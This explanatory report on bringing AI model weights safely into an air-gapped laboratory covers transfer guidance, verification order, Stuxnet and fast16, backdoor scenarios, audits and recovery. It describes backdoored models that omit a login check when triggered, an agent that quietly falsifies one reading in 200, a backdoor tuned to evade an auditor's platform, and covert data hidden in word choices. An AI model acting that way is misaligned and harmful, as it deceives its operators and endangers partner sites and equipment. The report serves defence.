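Separating the two jobs matters because the converter has to read the complex original, and a malicious file might exploit a bug in the converter to take it over. The verifier accepts only the simple format and never opens the original, so it can be a very small program with little for an attacker to exploit, and some vendors build it in hardware. The Australian centre also recommends that the software that handles complex files be reset between sessions, so that one bad file cannot affect the next.

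A verifier is only as good as its description of the format. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus draws on a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and calls for a precise model of the format at the level of the transmitted data, from which developers should generate the checking code automatically. Hand-written parsers are prone to the kind of size error that affected llama.cpp in 2026.

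#### The UK's new guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) built its older import pattern on this method. Glasswall, a vendor, summarises the pattern as converting complex files to simple, verifiable ones and preventing active code from running at the destination. The NCSC also had 13 security principles for products that connect two networks. Each described protection against a particular type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*.

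In May 2026 the NCSC replaced this approach for new designs. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports six new design principles and says that template patterns for secure transfers had not yet been published. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is deprecating the original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. The older principles remain part of the NCSC's assurance scheme for now.

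NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves. It rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. The guidance is meant for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy unknown flaws and combine them.

Transforming and verifying can still be part of such a pipeline, and the Australian and New Zealand rules continue to recommend conversion. But a laboratory designing a new import route should not cite the old UK pattern as current. A pipeline also suits AI imports better, because no single device could check a publisher's signature, convert the weights and test how the model behaves.

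### What transformation does to weights

For weights, safetensors already serves as the simple format, and a small verifier can check that each tensor's size matches its dimensions.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes its code but not a backdoor in the weights, because a gateway that preserves what a model has learned also preserves anything an attacker trained into it. Converting a document to page images likewise removes hidden programs but keeps any false statements in the text.

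The Australian centre prefers conversions that lose some information, since these can also destroy hidden data. Weights have a great deal of room for it. If somebody used only the last bit of each weight in the laboratory's model, the space would come to:

70.6 billion bits ÷ 8 ≈ 8.8 billion bytes, or 8.8 GB

A file with data hidden in its weights would still satisfy every rule of the format. Compressing the weights to four bits each would probably destroy the hidden data, but it can activate a backdoor as well as disable one.

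### An order for the steps

Because rewriting a file breaks the publisher's signature, the laboratory should work in this order:

1. *Verify* the original files against the publisher's signature and digests.
2. *Transform* them on a disposable machine, and record the digests of the input and output.
3. *Test* the transformed files, using the software and settings that the isolated servers will use.
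4. *Re-sign* the approved files with the laboratory's own key.
5. *Transfer* them on a freshly formatted drive or through a diode.
6. *Verify* the laboratory's signature and every digest on the isolated side, and reject any extra file.

Changing the order weakens the result:

| Change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Transform before verifying | Staff have no proof that they started from the publisher's file |
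| Test before transforming | The servers run a file that nobody has tested |
| Re-sign before testing | A model that fails its tests already has a valid laboratory signature, so someone could still import it |
| Verify only before the transfer | A change on the staging machine or the drive goes unnoticed |

The signing key should not be on the machine that transforms the files, because an intruder on that machine could sign a replacement. Keeping the key on a separate device is not enough if the device signs whatever digest that machine sends. The person signing should compare that digest with the one a different machine computed for the test record.

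For Meta's main model, the laboratory can skip the second step because the weights are already in safetensors. Staff can then check Meta's published digests on both sides of the air gap, and the laboratory's signature only adds a record of approval. This chain of verification is stronger than conversion can offer, which is a good reason not to rewrite a file that is already in a simple format. The contractor's pickle adapter needs all six steps.

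### Large files

Many organisations set up their import controls for documents and software updates. Weight files of 4 to 5 GB can exceed a malware scanner's size limit, and some scanners skip oversized files or examine only part of them. The scanner may then report "no threats found" for weights it never scanned. Staff should find out the scanner's limit, and the log should record "skipped" separately from "clean".

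The scanner's size limit matters little for safetensors files, because a format check does more than a malware scan to establish that the file holds only tensors. It is a greater concern for container images, whose layers can also be several gigabytes and are full of programs. If a layer is too big for the scanner, staff can unpack it on the staging machine and scan the files inside.

The Australian centre advises that gateways monitor the size and volume of traffic and act when either exceeds a threshold. A 140 GB model may well exceed a threshold set for documents. Raising the threshold permanently would also let through other large transfers that nobody approved. A temporary exception for the files on one signed manifest is safer.

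The time needed is modest. At 150 MB a second, each full read or write of the model takes about 16 minutes. Copying it to the drive, scanning it before and after the trip, and copying it off again takes:

4 × 16 = 64 minutes

### Machines and people that handle everything

An intruder who controls the staging machine can interfere with every step before the transfer and falsify the results. Every drive also passes through the scanning station, so one infected drive could infect many others. The malicious Trivy images of March 2026 show that the scanner itself can introduce malware.

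A laboratory can reduce this risk by using one machine for downloads, another for conversion and testing, and a third for signing. It can also restore each machine from a known copy after every import. Using three machines doesn't add much protection if one administrator account controls all of them. The Australian centre asks that duties be separated so that no single person can change a gateway's components from end to end.

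Insiders are hard to stop with media procedures because the procedures authorise them. An approved courier can replace a file on an approved drive, although the final signature check will catch this unless the courier also has the signing key. An administrator on the isolated side can replace the file after that check. Hindustan Times reported that in November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, described insiders as the threat to his country's air-gapped military networks.

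Official rules tend to be stricter about data exports than imports. GCSB requires a trusted approver, from a strictly limited list, to authorise everything that moves to a less sensitive system. For imports, it holds the user accountable and requires filtering and audits, but not the same approval. This makes sense when the main fear is a leak. A laboratory that worries about poisoned models should also require two people to approve each import, neither of whom requested it.

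People also bypass import controls by accident or out of impatience. The Australian centre warns that users may try to move data across an air gap in an uncontrolled way. The pilots in Henkel's account used the same flash drives on classified and unclassified systems without understanding the danger. If approval for a small adapter takes two months, somebody will eventually be tempted to bring it in on a personal drive, skipping all six steps. The laboratory should therefore publish how long an import normally takes and provide a quicker route for small files, with the same checks but fewer meetings.

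## What a poisoned model or image can do without a network

A poisoned file that passes every check still cannot contact its author from behind the laboratory's air gap. Neither the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 nor the agents in the SilentCall experiment could have sent stolen credentials to an outside address from there. But much of the harm a bad file can do requires no outside contact, and an attacker who knows that the target is isolated can plan for it.

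### Which harms need a way out

| Harm | Does it need an outside connection? | What it needs inside |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | Yes, but a drive or an exported file can replace a network | Access to the data |
| Remote control | Yes, in both directions | A program that carries out new commands |
| Sabotage | No | Permission to change files or equipment |
| Spreading to nearby machines | No | An internal network or shared drives |
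| Bad output that people act on | No | A person or program that trusts the output |

An air gap hinders remote control more than any other harm, because the attacker needs to see the result of one command before sending the next. Removable drives can still make remote control possible, but slow. In the Ruby Jumper campaign, the malware kept a hidden folder on each drive. Park describes how it checked that folder for a command file with the identifier of the computer it was running on, ran the command if the identifier matched, and saved the results to the drive. With one courier trip every 30 days, an attacker would get about 12 exchanges a year.

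Sabotage does not need a network if the attacker sets the instructions in advance. But the attacker must know a good deal about the target beforehand and cannot correct mistakes later. A backdoor suits this kind of attack because the model's weights already contain both the trigger condition and the response.

Weights cannot spread by themselves because they are only numbers that another program reads. Code in a malicious container image can spread to other machines, especially if it escapes to the host and obtains the credentials for the isolated registry. An agent allowed to run commands on other machines could also spread malicious files.

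### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage inside an isolated plant. It reprogrammed the controllers that run industrial equipment, and its probable target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the target computers were unlikely to have internet access, so the attackers put every function needed for the sabotage into the malware. Infected machines passed newer versions to one another over the local network. Stuxnet also hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controllers' code.

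How Stuxnet entered the plant is only partly known. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had infected, and Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec suggests that a contractor or an insider then brought Stuxnet to the target, possibly on a removable drive, but labels this speculation. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes a more definite analysis, in which the attackers infected contractors and relied on them to carry the malware in on mobile devices and USB sticks.

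An older version, Stuxnet 0.5, is a closer parallel to a poisoned model. It was circulating by November 2007, and Symantec found that it spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Engineers would have had good reason to carry such files into a plant.

The damage is also an estimate. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the highest number installed there. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a preliminary assessment, considered Stuxnet a plausible cause:

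- One attack sequence sped up the motors for 15 minutes, restored normal operation, and waited about 27 days before the next attack.
- The code contained a motor frequency that almost exactly matched the normal frequency of Iran's centrifuges.
- Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor controls that Stuxnet targeted, or rule out poor manufacturing. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during those months. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the same institute's later view that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges and had slowed Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it.

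Stuxnet therefore shows that attackers can build sabotage tools that work without a connection back to them, even if the exact damage it did remains uncertain. Symantec thought that the work might have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus many other people, and the attackers needed detailed plans of the plant. A backdoor in a model takes much less work, but it can cause physical damage only through what people or programs do with the model's output.

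### Wrong results that look right

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program with components from 2005 that altered precision calculation software as the computer read it from disk. The software still ran, but some of its results were wrong, so people who relied on them could make bad decisions. The malware also copied itself across the facility, so that someone who repeated a calculation on a nearby computer would get the same wrong answer.

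Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up analysis, found that the malware targeted simulations used in nuclear weapons research. Its developers had designed it to stay inside the target's network, where it could work without sending anything out. How the users reacted is unknown, so fast16 is evidence that attackers could build such malware, but not of what they achieved with it.

Planted errors may be harder to notice in a language model than in a calculation program. Engineers will look for a fault when a simulation gives an odd result, but people are used to occasional mistakes from language models and may ask again instead.

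### A coding model whose software leaves the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory's programmers use the contractor's fine-tuned model to write a program for exchanging maintenance data with partner sites. The model has a backdoor that makes it leave out one login check when it writes code for data exchange. The program works, a reviewer approves it, and staff export it from the isolated network through the normal process. Some partners run it on computers connected to the internet. The attacker knows which check is missing and can break into those computers without ever having communicated with the model.

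A similar but weaker effect has occurred in a real model, apparently by accident. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under neutral instructions and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task. In one case, the model's reply described severely flawed code as following best practice. CrowdStrike thinks that DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, but that training it to follow Chinese political rules may have had this side effect.

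The evidence has some weaknesses. CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings and collected 250 answers to each, so a few wordings would probably have stood out by chance, although several of the wordings that stood out concerned the same sensitive subjects. Another AI model graded the code and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

A shift of this size is hard to notice in ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the laboratory would need to grade about 400 answers with the suspected trigger and 400 without it. A planted backdoor can have a larger effect and still go undetected in testing. In *FloatDoor* (2026), the backdoor raised the rate of exploitable code by 37.3 percentage points on the attacker's chosen computing platform but by only 3.9 on the auditor's.

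Human reviewers are an unreliable safeguard against insecure code from a model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave three programming tasks to 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts. Some used a poisoned code generator, some used a tool that completes code as the developer types, and some had no AI tool. Those with the code generator accepted its insecure code in 70% to 90% of instances. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

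Both studies are small or old, so their exact rates may not apply to today's developers and models. But current models write much better code, which could make reviewers less suspicious. The laboratory should run automated security tests on any program before exporting it, and ask reviewers to look specifically for missing checks, because confirming that the program works won't reveal the backdoor.

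### An agent that alters records

Suppose the same model works as an agent that reads inspection reports and updates the maintenance database. After a certain date, it changes one in 200 readings to a value within the normal range. Staff see nothing wrong and postpone a necessary pump repair.

The model cannot change the database by itself. Tanveer points out that a tool request is only text until other software interprets it, checks that it is authorised, and passes it to a program with the necessary permissions. Some of the backdoored models in Tanveer's experiments wrote tool requests, but Tanveer did not test whether an agent system would carry them out.

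These checks can stop a request to delete the whole database or to run an unfamiliar command. They are much less useful against false readings, because the agent's job requires permission to enter readings, and a false reading has the same format as a true one.

An occasional audit may also miss the changes. If somebody compares 100 randomly chosen entries with the original reports, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

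1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The auditor would have to check about 600 entries to have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. It is better to have an ordinary program, with no AI, compare every number in the database with the number in the report. This works only if the reports record readings in a consistent form, which is a good reason to require one.

### The ways out that remain

An isolated site usually has to send something out for its work to be useful to others. The laboratory exports reports and software. A site that trains a model jointly with others, as the three laboratories that share Venado do, also sends out weights, which could carry a backdoor to its partners.

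A model could hide a small amount of data in an ordinary report. If the text has 256 places where either of two words would do equally well, the choice of words can carry 256 bits:

256 choices × 1 bit = 256 bits, or 32 bytes

That is enough for an encryption key but far too little for a collection of documents. The attacker would also have to train the model to do this, give it access to the secret, and obtain the report. An attacker stealing a large amount of data is therefore much more likely to use a drive. Having a person rewrite sensitive reports before export would probably destroy a message that depends on exact wording.

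Export reviewers mostly look for secrets that should stay inside, so they could approve a program that is missing a login check. The laboratory needs a separate security review for software.

Drives that return to the connected side are easier to control. A laboratory that imports a few models a year can keep every import drive on the isolated side permanently, or destroy it after use. Exports then leave on separate drives, and staff on the connected side can run the same manifest check on them as on imports.

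### Limiting the damage

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the eight-nation guidance, recommends it for AI software. The maintenance agent could be allowed to read reports and propose changes to readings, but not to delete entries or edit the log of its own actions. The argument for it is that a harmful request has no effect if the agent lacks permission to carry it out, but the guidance gives no measurements of how much this helps.

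Blocking the inference server's outgoing connections, even to other machines on the isolated network, mainly keeps malware from spreading. Stuxnet spread through shared folders and flaws in Windows network services, and fast16 copied itself through file shares with weak administrator passwords. Neither could have spread over the network from a machine that couldn't open connections to others. But the server can still answer requests, so blocking these connections doesn't prevent bad output.

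Human approval works best for a small number of important actions. If the agent makes 200 changes a day and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer needs more than three hours a day and will probably start approving changes without reading them. The experiment by Oh and colleagues suggests that even professionals accept plausible output too readily. The approval screen should show the old value, the new value and the relevant part of the source document. It should not rely on the agent's summary, which may leave out a hidden command.

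The laboratory can also give the same task to a second model and investigate when the answers differ. NCSC New Zealand recommends comparing models trained on different data, but warns that the method is complex and may be impractical for lower-risk uses. If two sound models disagree on 5% of 5,000 daily requests, staff have 250 harmless differences to investigate every day, so it makes sense to compare only the answers that lead to important actions.

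The second model must be unlikely to share the first one's flaws. SentinelOne notes that checking a calculation on a separate system would have defeated fast16, but that another computer on the same network might have been infected too. Similarly, models with the same parent can share a flaw. Several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, so comparing one of them with Qwen might reveal little. Two models that the same contractor fine-tuned on the same reports would be an equally poor pair. Meta's original is a useful comparison for the contractor's model because the contractor had no part in making it, though any backdoor already in Meta's release could affect both.

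Logging helps staff find and repair harm, though it does not prevent it. According to the guidance, monitoring inputs and outputs can reveal outliers that may indicate a backdoor. For each action, the laboratory should record the request, the model's digest and output, and the old and new values. The database rather than the agent should record changes, and neither the agent nor its server should be able to edit past log entries.

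The laboratory also needs to keep its logs for a long time. The earliest Stuxnet sample in Symantec's dossier dates from a year before the worm was discovered, and no one publicly described fast16 for more than 20 years. If the laboratory deletes its logs after 90 days, it may not be able to tell what a bad model did during most of its time in service. The logs will contain sensitive material, so they need the same protection as the records.

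### How an isolated site learns that a file is bad

Often the publisher or a security company discovers the problem first, and the news appears on the internet, which the isolated side cannot reach. Someone on the connected side should therefore keep a list of everything the laboratory has imported and check it against new warnings every day. The contract with the fine-tuning contractor should require prompt notice of any incident, in line with the guidance on suppliers.

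When a warning arrives about a bad file, an authorised person can carry the file's digest across on paper the same day instead of waiting for the monthly courier. Staff should confirm the warning with its source before acting, because an attacker could send a false one to make the laboratory withdraw a good model.

The laboratory may also be the first to discover the problem, especially if the attacker chose a trigger found only in the laboratory's work. Users need a simple way to report strange output. Somebody also has to compare the reports, because a wrong pump reading looks like an ordinary mistake until nine others turn out to have begun on the same date. If the evidence is classified, the laboratory should settle in advance what it may tell the supplier, since other customers may have the same file.

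### Finding every copy and derivative

Searching for the bad file's digest finds exact copies only. Staff can find merged, compressed and other derived versions by following the records:

1. Put the digest of the bad artefact on a list.
2. Search registries, servers, backups and drives for every digest on the list.
3. Add every artefact whose record names something on the list as a parent, a component or a source of training data.
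4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

Suppose the contractor's adapter turns out to be bad. In the first round, staff find a model they made by merging the adapter with Llama. In the second, they find a four-bit copy of that model. In the third, they find a container image with the copy built in, and a smaller model they trained on practice questions generated with the copy. The digest search alone would have found only the adapter. The smaller model may be harmless, but staff should quarantine it until they have tested it.

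The model registry and bills of materials that the guidance recommends supply most of the records for this search. They don't list unrecorded copies, so staff should also look for model files that have no registry entry. Reading 10 terabytes of storage at 150 MB a second takes about 19 hours, so it can be done over a weekend.

### Restoring a clean version

The first step is to block the listed digests and stop every server using them. Removing a file from the registry is not enough, because a running server keeps the weights in memory until someone stops it. Staff should keep one sealed copy of the bad file, along with the logs, for the investigation.

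Recovery depends on the kind of harm. If a malicious image or pickle file ran code, staff should rebuild the affected machines from trusted copies and replace every credential that the code could have read. If a backdoored model only answered questions, replacing it may be enough. If the model acted as an agent, staff have to check the log for commands that could have changed the machine to decide which response is needed.

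The laboratory can return to service quickly if it keeps the previous approved model and its matching image inside the air gap. For the main model, this takes only about 140 GB of storage. The laboratory needs to check the older version before using it, since it may derive from the same compromised parent, and its image may contain flaws that publishers have since fixed. A site that uses The Update Framework also has to issue new signed files that list the old model, because its servers will reject the old files as a rollback.

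Returning to an older version may not end a determined attack. Symantec found signs that fast16's developers added support for an older version of a simulation program after they had already targeted a newer one. Users may have noticed odd results and gone back to the older version, leading the attackers to target it too. If the laboratory does not know how the bad file got in, it should suspend further imports by that route.

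Replacing the model does not correct the work it has already done. Staff can use the log to reverse the agent's changes to the maintenance database, but backups made after the first false reading will contain the same errors. Staff should also recheck the pumps whose repairs they postponed, test every program the coding model helped write, and warn the partner sites that received any of those programs.
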